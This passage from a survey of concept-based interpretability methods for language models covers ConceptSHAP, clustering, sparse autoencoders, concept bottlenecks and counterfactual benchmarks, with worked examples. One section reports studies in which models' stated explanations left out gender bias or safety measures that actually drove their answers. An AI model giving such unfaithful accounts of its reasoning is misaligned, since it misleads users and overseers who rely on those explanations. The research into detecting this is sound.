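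| Concept | Some frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average score after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, doesn't | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

All four additions moved the score in the expected direction. Concept 2 had a much weaker effect than Concept 1, even though it has the highest ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that Concept 2 catches mildly negative reviews that Concept 1 misses. That is plausible, since ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept adds to accuracy, not how strongly it moves the score. But the four values add up to only 0.90, and by definition they should add up to the completeness of 0.97, so small differences between them deserve little weight.

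High completeness is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Completeness compares accuracy on the true labels, so a set of concepts could score 1 even if its mistakes fall on different reviews from the model's. The network $g$ can also combine the concept scores in ways the model never does. And with only two labels, a single direction that separates favourable from unfavourable passages might be nearly complete but reveal little about which features of a review the model uses.

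### Clusters of words in context

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied how a pre-trained BERT groups words rather than what it predicts. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the model and kept the activations of about 210,000 word occurrences at each layer. Their clustering algorithm starts with every occurrence in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that least increases the total squared distance between activations and their cluster's mean, until 1,000 clusters remain.

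Because activations depend on context, similar-looking words can fall into different clusters. For example, one cluster contained decimals used as percentages, and a neighbouring one contained decimals used for sums of money. To name the clusters, three annotators read the words of 279 final-layer clusters in their original sentences. They judged 243 (87%) meaningful and used 174 different labels for them. Only 30% of all the final layer's clusters matched a part of speech, even though a match required only 90% of a cluster's words to share the tag. A researcher who tested only a standard list of grammatical categories would have missed most of the rest. One cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "granny", which suggests that BERT associates those jobs with women.

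A cluster can be meaningful without affecting what the model does, and this BERT had no task whose answers could depend on the clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) relates the clusters more closely to predictions by including the marker at the start of each input in the clustering, along with the words. If the markers of negative reviews fell into a cluster with "dull" and "tedious", that would connect the label with a concept, but only through the similarity of their activations.

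The method is also hard to scale, because its memory use grows with the square of the number of activations. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 activations require about 400 gigabytes, so clustering all five million words in their sentences would have required about 250,000 gigabytes. They saved memory by discarding function words and any word that occurred more than ten times. In a collection of few-shot prompts, "positive" and "negative" would recur as labels in every prompt, so the same filter would remove the words that define the task.

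### Several concepts in one sentence

Clustering assigns each activation to a single group, but a sentence can praise the actors and criticise the plot. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, allow for this with non-negative matrix factorisation. They take sentences from texts to which a fine-tuned classifier gives a certain label, and stack the sentences' activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per sentence. They then look for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is as close to $A$ as possible:

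$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a sentence contains. If the concepts are $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 3, 1)$, a sentence with the activation $(2, 1.5, 1.5)$ contains 1 unit of the first and 0.5 of the second. Since the amounts can't be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make each one easier to interpret.

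To measure a concept's importance, Jourdan and colleagues multiply the amounts in $U$ by random masks $M$, rebuild the activations, and record how the classifier's output $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance that remains on average when all the other masks are fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_j,\ j \neq i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

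Suppose $Y = 3M_1 - M_2$, with each mask independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first concept contributes 2.25 to the variance and the second 0.25, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The index includes a concept's interactions with others, but it has no sign, so the 0.1 doesn't show that the second concept lowers the output.

To name the concepts, the researchers delete words from a sentence one at a time and measure how much of each concept disappears. They highlight the words that matter most to each one and choose a name by hand, such as "boring/stupid movie". They acknowledge that another person might choose a different name.

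They tested the importance scores on RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol index changed the output faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than in reverse order. This is direct evidence that the ranking reflects what the classifier uses, though it doesn't show that the concepts' names are right. To test what the concepts mean, they used a RoBERTa model trained only to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3. They compared its concepts with passages that people had marked as describing appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 concepts, the average F1 score was 47, against 41 for the best competing method. But they used the same annotated reviews to choose the best-matching concept for each aspect, so the match looks closer than it would on new reviews.

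The factorisation requires non-negative activations. Jourdan and colleagues therefore added a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to the classification head before fine-tuning. Doing the same to a prompted model would mean altering and retraining it, so the explanation would describe a different model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs neither a classification task nor non-negative activations. It is a small network that learns to copy another model's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, it encodes an activation $h$ of $D$ numbers as a vector $z$ of many more numbers, most of them zero, and then decodes $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. In a common version,

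$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term of the loss rewards accurate copying, and the second penalises active units. Each unit is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction in activation space.

There are more features than numbers in the activation because a model may represent more properties than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a two-dimensional activation can represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. If the first two are both present with strength 1, each appears at half its true strength. Superposition therefore works only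 when few concepts occur together, and the sparsity penalty is based on the same assumption.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strength of features. If a feature's true strength is 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is smallest when $z_k = 2.5$. TopK autoencoders avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest values and setting the others to zero.

To name a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most, often using a language model to draft the description. They can also use the feature's direction to steer the model. Training the autoencoder requires only unlabelled text and doesn't change the language model's weights, so the procedure works equally well on base and assistant models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that the procedure takes far less computation than training the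 language model did, and that it produces more interpretable features than comparable methods. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cites a later use, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large assistant model. Of the search methods described here, this one therefore has the best evidence of having carried over to the models now in wide use.

### Whether the features belong to the model

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* presents the method as a step towards the ambitious goal of listing all of a model's features, which developers could use to guarantee, for instance, that the model will not deceive people. Such a guarantee requires the list to reflect the model itself rather than one particular run of the autoencoder.

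Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those with the penalty shown above, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

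Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, and found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also used artificial data with known features to show how an unstable feature can still reflect something real. If a concept occupies a plane instead of a single direction, one run might find features at 0 and 90 degrees in that plane, and another might find features at 45 and 135 degrees. Both pairs span the same plane, even though no feature in one pair matches a feature in the other.

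This answers the suspicion that most features are noise. But it doesn't make the list of features complete, because a researcher naming individual features would still write different names after each run. A rare feature can also have little effect on average but a large effect in the few texts where it occurs, and a guarantee against deception would depend on such cases.

A more basic objection to naming features is that, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), automatic interpretability scores do not separate trained models from models with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. An autoencoder could therefore find a feature that responds to the word "joy", and a description of that feature would be clear and accurate. So a good score cannot show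 that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to intervene on it and measure the effect.

Steering is one such intervention. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, found that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Prompting is hard to beat when the aim is to get a known concept into a text, because a user can simply ask for it. One of the benchmark's prompts, for example, is a request to answer an instruction while bringing in a named concept, "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent".

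In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that the benchmark underestimated autoencoders. With better selection and labelling of features, they came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But their full procedure is supervised, so it loses the main advantage of autoencoders, that nobody has to specify the concepts in advance. A second finding is more relevant to explanation. When they selected features using only the parts of the procedure that concern interpretability, steering with those features still tended to produce what the labels described. If that result holds up, at least some labels describe what a feature does to the output as well as when it is active. The dispute over steering does not settle how useful features are for discovering something nobody has thought to look for.

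### Models that must use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids the naming problem by fixing the names before training. As Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) explain in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, one layer has a unit for each concept, and the final classifier receives only those units' values. For the film review about the dragging plot and the joyful leads, the layer might output 0.9 for "good acting" and 0.8 for "slow plot". If the classifier's weights are 2 and −1.5, the score is $2 \times 0.9 - 1.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, and the label is "positive". Setting "good acting" to zero would change the score to −1.2 and the label to "negative". The weights are a global explanation that needs no further estimation, because the classifier uses them to compute its answer.

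Building concepts into a model requires training data labelled for the concepts as well as for the task. Lee and colleagues describe attempts to avoid the need for concept labels by taking the concepts from a knowledge base, a list of common words or a language model, and automatically scoring each input's similarity to them. This saves labour but again raises doubt about whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

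Even with human labels, other information can leak into the concept scores. The scores are decimals, and training for accuracy on the task rewards the network for putting anything useful into them. A score for "good acting" might rise slightly whenever a review mentions an award. One way to detect leakage is to train a second classifier on people's yes-or-no judgements of the same concepts. If that classifier reaches 80% accuracy and the bottleneck model reaches 90%, the scores contain something that the judgements don't. Some of this extra information may be legitimate, because a score can reflect how good the acting was, not only whether it was good. A stricter check is to predict an unrelated property, such as the film's genre, from the scores. If the scores predict genre much better than the human judgements do, information is leaking.

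Text generation makes the problem worse. The next word depends on grammar, topic and everything written so far, and no manageable list of concepts covers all that. A generator with a bottleneck therefore needs unnamed units alongside the named concepts, but those units can carry the concepts too. If they also encode that a review is favourable, turning down the "praise" unit may leave the text unchanged, and the named unit no longer explains much. A developer can test for this by training a classifier to detect praise from the unnamed units alone, and can also train the generator so that such a classifier fails. Neither step guarantees that the unnamed units carry no information about praise, since a stronger classifier might still detect it.

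Post-hoc methods have a similar gap. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues point out that a method that can turn activations into concepts and back effectively creates a bottleneck in an existing model. The concepts don't explain whatever the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ leaves out of the original activations $h$. Researchers can measure how much the missing part matters by running the rest of the model on $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$ and comparing the output probabilities.

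### Predicting a model from its concepts

Faithful concepts may still be useless to a reader. Poché and colleagues therefore tested whether explanations help someone predict a model's outputs, a property called simulatability. Because studies with people would have been too expensive at the scale they wanted, they used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the reader. It received a description of the task. It usually also received 20 texts with the labels that the studied model had given them, and in some conditions the most important concepts for each label. It then had to predict the studied model's labels for 20 new texts. The studied model had mislabeled about half of these texts, so a reader that labeled them correctly would match it only about half the time.

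The study covered more than 23,000 combinations of settings. The datasets were film reviews from two sources, short biographies labelled by occupation, and tweets labelled by emotion. The researchers took all concepts from the last activation before the output. They compared five ways of finding directions: matrix factorisation, sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis (PCA), singular value decomposition (SVD) and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that vary independently. They also compared two ways of naming the directions. Listing the five words that activated a direction most worked better than having a language model propose concepts with example sentences and giving each direction the concept whose sentences activated it most.

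Explanations helped much less when the labels had their ordinary names. The table gives the average change in the reader's accuracy, in percentage points, for the three best ways of finding concepts:

| | Ordinary label names | Labels renamed "Class_0" and so on |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts given without examples | +1.7 | +15.0 |
| Concepts added to examples | −0.3 | +5.8 |

Poché and colleagues suspect that when the labels had ordinary names, GPT-4o-mini did the task itself and ignored the concepts. With anonymous labels the concepts did help, but the 15-point improvement probably overstates what the reader learned about the model. Without examples, a reader can't know what "Class_0" means, and a list containing "surgery" and "scalpel" reveals it. Any list of words typical of surgeons would reveal it too, whether or not the model relied on those words. The 5.8-point improvement with examples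 is better evidence, because the examples already partly show what each label means. Once the reader had the global explanations, explanations of individual examples didn't help further.

Matrix factorisation ranked first overall, and also when two Gemini models served as readers. It beat no explanation in 65% of comparisons, but beat a baseline that treated every number in the activation as a concept in only 53%, with an average advantage of one percentage point. PCA and SVD ranked below no explanation. On the IMDB film reviews, which are longer, even sparse autoencoders and ICA did worse than no explanation. Poché and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated sparse autoencoders because they used an early kind.

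They also compared simulatability with other measures of quality. Completeness, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with simulatability. A measure of how well the reconstructed activations preserve the output probabilities had a correlation of 0.46. The strongest correlation, −0.62, was with the share of its concepts that a method activated on each text, so methods that activated a larger share tended to help the reader less. This supports the preference for sparse concepts, at least when the reader is a language model. It is unknown whether people would rank the methods in the same order. When Schrouff and colleagues gave people global concept scores for an image classifier, the scores did not improve people's predictions.

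*ConSim* also bears directly on the comparison between fine-tuned and prompted models. Two of its models, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and T5 (which has both an encoder and a decoder), were fine-tuned for each dataset. The third, Llama 3 8B, received the task in a prompt, and the researchers compared the scores of its label words. These are the ranks of four of the six options that could be applied to all three models:

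| Option | DistilBERT, fine-tuned | T5, fine-tuned | Llama 3 8B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 1 (tied) | 2 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1 (tied) | 1 | 2 |
| Every number as a concept | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No explanation | 3 | 3 | 6 (tied) |

The same two methods do best in both settings, which is some evidence that a method's success on fine-tuned classifiers predicts its success on a prompted one. This evidence is limited because the models also differ in size and architecture, and ranks don't show how large the benefits were. The comparison also covers only prompts with a fixed set of possible answers, and only activations at the end of the computation, where they are closest to the label. Matrix factorisation, which did best overall, is missing from the table. Poché and colleagues could use it only on versions of DistilBERT and T5 that they had fine-tuned with an added ReLU, so they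 did not test it on the prompted model.

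## Measuring a concept's effect by rewriting the text

Researchers can also measure a concept's effect by editing the concept in the text, keeping the rest the same, and recording how the output changes. This method needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs, not its activations, so it works on a prompted model behind a commercial interface as well as on a fine-tuned BERT.

Suppose a model outputs the probability that a restaurant review is positive, and someone rewrites three reviews so that the food is bad:

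| Review | Original | With bad food | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

If $x$ is a review, $x'$ its rewritten version and $f$ the model's output, the individual concept effect is the change for one review, and the average concept effect is the mean over $n$ reviews:

$$\text{individual effect} = f(x') - f(x), \qquad \text{average effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x'_i) - f(x_i)\big]$$

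Here the average is about −0.27. Each individual effect is a local explanation, and the average is a global one. The average doesn't show that Review C's probability stayed the same, and if bad food raised the probability for some reviews and lowered it for others, those effects would partly cancel. Some researchers therefore average the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs. When a model chooses among several labels, each effect is a list of numbers, one per label.

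A rewrite makes the whole change instead of a tiny one, so it largely avoids the gradient saturation that can affect TCAV. But $x'$ is difficult to get right, because it should be the review that the same diner would have written about the same evening if nothing but the food had been different. Researchers call such a text a counterfactual, and nobody can observe it for real reviews.

### Concepts that occur together

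It takes less work to compare real reviews that praise the food with real reviews that criticise it, but the result can be badly wrong because restaurants with bad food often have bad service too. Suppose a model ignores food and gives a probability of 0.9 to reviews that describe good service and 0.3 to reviews that describe bad service. If service is good in 80% of the reviews that praise the food and in 20% of those that criticise it, the average probabilities are 0.78 and 0.42. The comparison suggests that bad food lowers the probability by 0.36, but its true effect is zero. Concept vectors have the same weakness when most examples of one concept also contain another.

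Programs could not yet write convincing counterfactuals when Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) published *CausaLM*, so they changed the model's representation of the text instead of the text itself. They trained BERT further on two kinds of task, one to make it lose information about the concept under study and one to make it keep information about a concept that tends to accompany it. The difference between the new model's predictions and the old one's estimates the effect of removing the concept. The procedure can estimate the effect of removing any opinion on food, but not of changing that opinion from good to bad. It also compares two differently trained models, so applying it to a prompted model would mean changing the weights that the explanation is supposed to describe.

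### Edited restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowdworkers to write the counterfactuals, starting from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. The workers edited each review towards goals concerning its food, service, ambience or noise, such as making the service bad or removing any opinion on the noise, and were told to leave everything else alone. This produced 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text as positive, negative or silent on each of the four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating of one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal.

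The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text word by word) to predict the star rating. All four learned the task from labelled reviews, so none was a prompted model. The researchers then used the edits to measure each concept's effect on each model. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98, so BERT gave service more weight than people did, and an explanation of BERT should report 1.42.

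With these measured effects as the standard, Abraham and colleagues tested six established explanation methods and a simple baseline. The baseline looks for another real review that matches the intended counterfactual on all four aspects, as predicted by a classifier, and uses the model's output for that review in place of $f(x')$. Two of the methods, TCAV and ConceptSHAP, use concept vectors, and CausaLM was a third. The others work as follows:

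- CONEXP takes the difference between average outputs for reviews with and without the concept, as in the misleading comparison above.
- S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the model's output from all four aspect labels, then changes one label.
- INLP repeatedly finds a direction in the activations that reveals the concept, and removes it.

The error is the distance between the effect a method predicts and the measured one. Abraham and colleagues used three distances. Suppose that the measured effect on the two labels "positive" and "negative" is (−0.6, 0.6). A method that predicts (−0.3, 0.3) has the direction right and the size wrong, so its cosine distance is 0 and its size error is 0.42. A method that predicts (0.6, −0.6) has the size right and the direction backwards, so its size error is 0 and its cosine distance is 2, the maximum. The third measure, Euclidean distance,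 penalises both kinds of mistake. These are the errors for BERT on the five-star task:

| Method | Cosine | Euclidean | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

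No method beat the baseline on all three measures, and the directions TCAV predicted were no better than chance. This is a poor result for widely used methods, though the test is partly unfair to TCAV. Abraham and colleagues had to adapt TCAV to predict effects on single reviews, and their version receives no information about the intended change. For a review that doesn't mention the food, it therefore predicts the same effect whether the edit makes the food good or bad, and one of those two predictions will probably point the wrong way. The test also covers only individual effects, so it doesn't show whether TCAV would rank food above noise across the whole dataset, which is closer to what a global explanation is meant to describe.

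A follow-up, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), trains a second model to imitate the model being explained on both original and counterfactual texts, and reports that this gives better explanations. However, the method requires training a separate imitator for each model to be explained.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

Rewriting thousands of reviews by hand is slow, but language models can now do the work. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review while keeping the others fixed. They also developed an alternative called matching, which was up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting. It picks the most similar real review that has the desired value of the concept. To measure similarity, they trained an encoder to place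 each review close to its ChatGPT counterfactuals and far from rewrites that changed the wrong aspect.

Their test is especially useful here because it included both kinds of model. Three were encoders fine-tuned on the restaurant reviews (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT), and two were Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, that received the task in a prompt without examples. The reference effects came from the human edits in CEBaB. Averaging the published errors over the three distances, separately for each group of models, gives:

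| Source of the counterfactual | Fine-tuned models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| T5 fine-tuned on human edits | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Abraham and colleagues' baseline | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The order is the same in both columns. Even random matches have lower errors for prompted models, so the lower errors there are more likely to come from these models' outputs changing less than from the methods explaining them better. The shared order is good evidence that the method transfers, but it is less surprising than it looks. The rewrites don't depend on the model under study, so when a rewrite resembles the human edit, any model will tend to produce similar outputs for both.

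Gat and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. They call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. They prove that good approximations to counterfactuals meet this condition, and that any method using only observed data can fail it, because a hidden concept could reverse the true order without changing the data. But the first result assumes that the rewrites produce the same outputs, on average, as true counterfactuals would, which may not hold for a particular language model's rewrites.

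### Comparing effects with stated reasons

Unlike a classifier, a prompted model can be asked to explain its answer, and measuring concept effects is a way to check the explanation. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

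To turn this comparison into a score, Matton and colleagues first have a second language model list the concepts in each question, suggest other values for them and write the counterfactuals. They define a concept's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers after the change, $P'$, and before it, $P$:

$$D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_y P'(y)\,\log\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

For the gender swap, this is $0.70 \log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 \log(0.30/0.74)$, or about 0.42. It would be 0 if the answers hadn't changed. The second number for each concept is how often the model's explanations cite it as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. Suppose that changing the ages had an effect of 0.05 and changing the traits 0.10, and that the explanations cited age 67% of the time, traits 84% and gender never. The correlation would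 be −0.95, because the explanations left out the concept with the largest effect.

A question contains few concepts, and each additional answer costs money, so estimates for single questions are noisy. Matton and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that pools information across a dataset. It assumes that related concepts have effects of similar size, so if gender matters in one hiring question, it probably matters in others. They applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, they found that some explanations hid the influence of bias and others that of safety measures. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

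Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, reached a compatible conclusion by checking whether models' explanations were consistent with the models' later answers. Faithfulness varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task, so a good result for one combination is no reason to trust another. For global explanations, this means that asking a prompted model which concepts it generally uses cannot replace measuring those concepts' effects.

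### When a rewrite changes more than one concept

A measured effect can be attributed to the named concept only if the rewrite changed nothing else that matters. One pair in CEBaB is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Most labellers found a negative opinion of the ambience in the first sentence and no opinion of it in the second, so the pair counts as removing a complaint about ambience. But the overall rating rose from one star to five, surely because the writer had reversed the whole verdict. The share of text that workers changed had two peaks, at about 28% and 77%, so large rewrites are not rare.

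One answer is to check the rewrites. Abraham and colleagues had people label all four aspects of every text, and Gat and colleagues used classifiers to discard ChatGPT rewrites that changed an aspect meant to stay fixed. Neither check can catch a change in something nobody labeled, such as tone. Another answer is to average over several rewrites. With ten ChatGPT rewrites per review instead of one, the average error for the version without examples fell from 0.32 to 0.29. Averaging evens out accidental changes, but if every rewrite that makes the food sound worse also makes the writer sound angrier, the average will include the effect of anger.

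Some concepts can't sensibly change alone. Changing a job applicant's age to 22 while leaving her 30 years of experience produces an absurd CV, and the model's output may change because of the absurdity rather than her age. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *LIBERTy* and define a concept's effect to include the resulting changes in other concepts.

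They do this by inventing the rules that connect the concepts. In their dataset of interviews with nurses, for example, a nurse's department depends on gender, race and random noise:

$$\text{department} = \text{round}(0.5 \times \text{gender} + 0.4 \times \text{race} + 0.4 + \text{noise})$$

In one of their examples, the nurse is a Black man (gender 1, race 0) in psychiatric care (department 2). Noise of 0.7 would produce this, since 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2. To create the counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise and change the gender to 0. The sum falls to 1.1, so the nurse works in intensive care (department 1) instead. GPT-4o writes both interviews from the lists of concept values, using the same template and background details about the nurse. It always chooses the most probable next token, so the wording isn't random. The result is a structural counterfactual,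 a text produced by rerunning the process that created the original with one value changed.

By this standard, when Toker and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the texts, its rewrites predicted the measured effects less well than most forms of matching did. Gat and colleagues had found the opposite. Toker and colleagues' explanation is that people and language models both edit a text as little as possible, so the earlier test measured how well a model imitates human editing. The best rewriter in that test was a small T5 trained on human edits, which fits this explanation.

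However, the effect of gender in LIBERTy includes any effect that gender has through the department. Someone who wants to know whether a model would treat the same CV differently if it came from a woman needs the effect with everything else fixed. Gemini also knew which concepts depended on which, but not the invented equations, so it could only guess how much changing one concept should change the others. Its errors show that it couldn't reproduce those equations, but they don't show that its rewrites are useless. Toker and colleagues reply that the equations needn't resemble the real world, because the aim is to predict how the model reacts to texts generated by this process. That supports using the benchmark to compare methods fairly, but it doesn't establish which effect a user should want.

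The structural counterfactuals are also imperfect, because GPT-4o rewrites the whole text and can change phrases unrelated to the concept. Human annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall but only 85% in the CVs, so some intended changes may be missing from the texts.

### The same methods on fine-tuned and prompted models

LIBERTy's three tasks are predicting violence against nurses from the interviews, diagnosing illness from forum posts, and grading CVs. Three of its five models, DeBERTa (an encoder), T5 and Qwen 2.5, were fine-tuned for each task, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o were prompted without examples. The two groups aren't fully distinct, because Qwen was already an assistant model and received a written instruction as well as the fine-tuning.

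The researchers mostly report averages over all five models, but averaging their detailed results separately for the two groups reveals more. "Error" is the average distance between predicted and measured individual effects. "Global order" is the share of concept pairs that a method ranks in the same order as their measured average effects, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error, fine-tuned | Error, prompted | Global order, fine-tuned | Global order, prompted |
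|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned for the task | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Matching, pre-trained DeBERTa | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

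On fine-tuned models, matching with a fine-tuned encoder has by far the lowest error. On prompted models, its error is still the lowest, but its lead over the next method is less than a third as large. The general sentence encoder, which had no training on these tasks, ranks the concepts as well as the fine-tuned encoder does. A researcher who relied on the results from fine-tuned models would therefore choose a good method, but would expect too much of it and overlook the simpler general encoder.

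This is probably because the fine-tuned encoder is also a DeBERTa trained to predict the same labels. It groups texts by what matters for those labels, and the fine-tuned models rely on much the same features. The prompted models were not trained on the labels. The error was between 0.11 and 0.19 when the model under study was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. But for Qwen it was 0.39 or 0.40 on every task, close to prompted Llama's 0.38 to 0.44. So the gap between the columns may be due as much to how closely the models resemble DeBERTa as to prompting.

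The methods that use activations did worst on the fine-tuned models. ConceptSHAP, with concept vectors from TCAV, had a global order score of only 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. This test is more relevant to ConceptSHAP than the one in CEBaB, because it requires a ranking over a whole dataset, which ConceptSHAP is designed to give. Although Llama's weights are public, Toker and colleagues didn't run ConceptSHAP on a prompted model, or LEACE, which erases a concept from the activations. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence on whether these methods do better or worse with prompts.

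Ranking concepts is also harder when they all matter about equally. In the violence task, changing any one of the seven concepts shifted Llama's output probabilities by a total of 0.21 to 0.23. With effects this close, a method could estimate each one almost correctly and still rank them in the wrong order, so low order scores for Llama on that task are weak evidence that a method is poor.

The measured effects themselves differ widely between models, as these totals for three of the CV concepts show:

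| Concept | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Qwen, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Work experience | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Race | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Education affects DeBERTa's predictions far more than experience does, but this is not true of GPT-4o or Qwen. The explanation therefore fails to carry over even between DeBERTa and Qwen, which were fine-tuned on the same CVs. Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is less sensitive to race, gender and age because of training meant to reduce bias. That may be part of the reason, especially since the prompt told GPT-4o to take demographic details into account. But GPT-4o also reacted less than DeBERTa to certificates and volunteering, which no one would train it to ignore, and in the violence task it reacted to race twice as strongly as DeBERTa did.

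## Describing in words what a module responds to

Rewriting a text shows how a concept affects a model's answer, but not which parts of the model respond to that concept. To find out what one part responds to, a researcher can run many texts through the model, record how strongly the part responds to each, and describe what the texts with the strongest responses have in common. People used to write these descriptions by hand, but since 2023 researchers have mostly had a second language model write them. This makes it practical to describe hundreds of thousands of neurons, far more than anyone could check by reading.

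### From short phrases to a scored description

Summarize and Score (SASC), a method from Singh and colleagues, treats a module as a function $f$ that maps a text to a number, such as a neuron's average activation, without looking at the module's inner workings.

To find texts that produce a strong response, SASC first runs every distinct three-word sequence from a large collection of text through the module and keeps the 50 with the highest values. It then gives 30 of these, chosen at random, to a helper model, originally GPT-3, which generates five candidates for a theme that they share. If the list included "a joy to" and "utterly charming performance", the candidates might include "praise" or "words about acting".

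The second step tests each candidate on new text. The helper writes ten sentences that fit the candidate and ten that don't, and SASC compares the module's responses to them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean } f(\text{related text}) - \text{mean } f(\text{unrelated text})}{\sigma_f}$$

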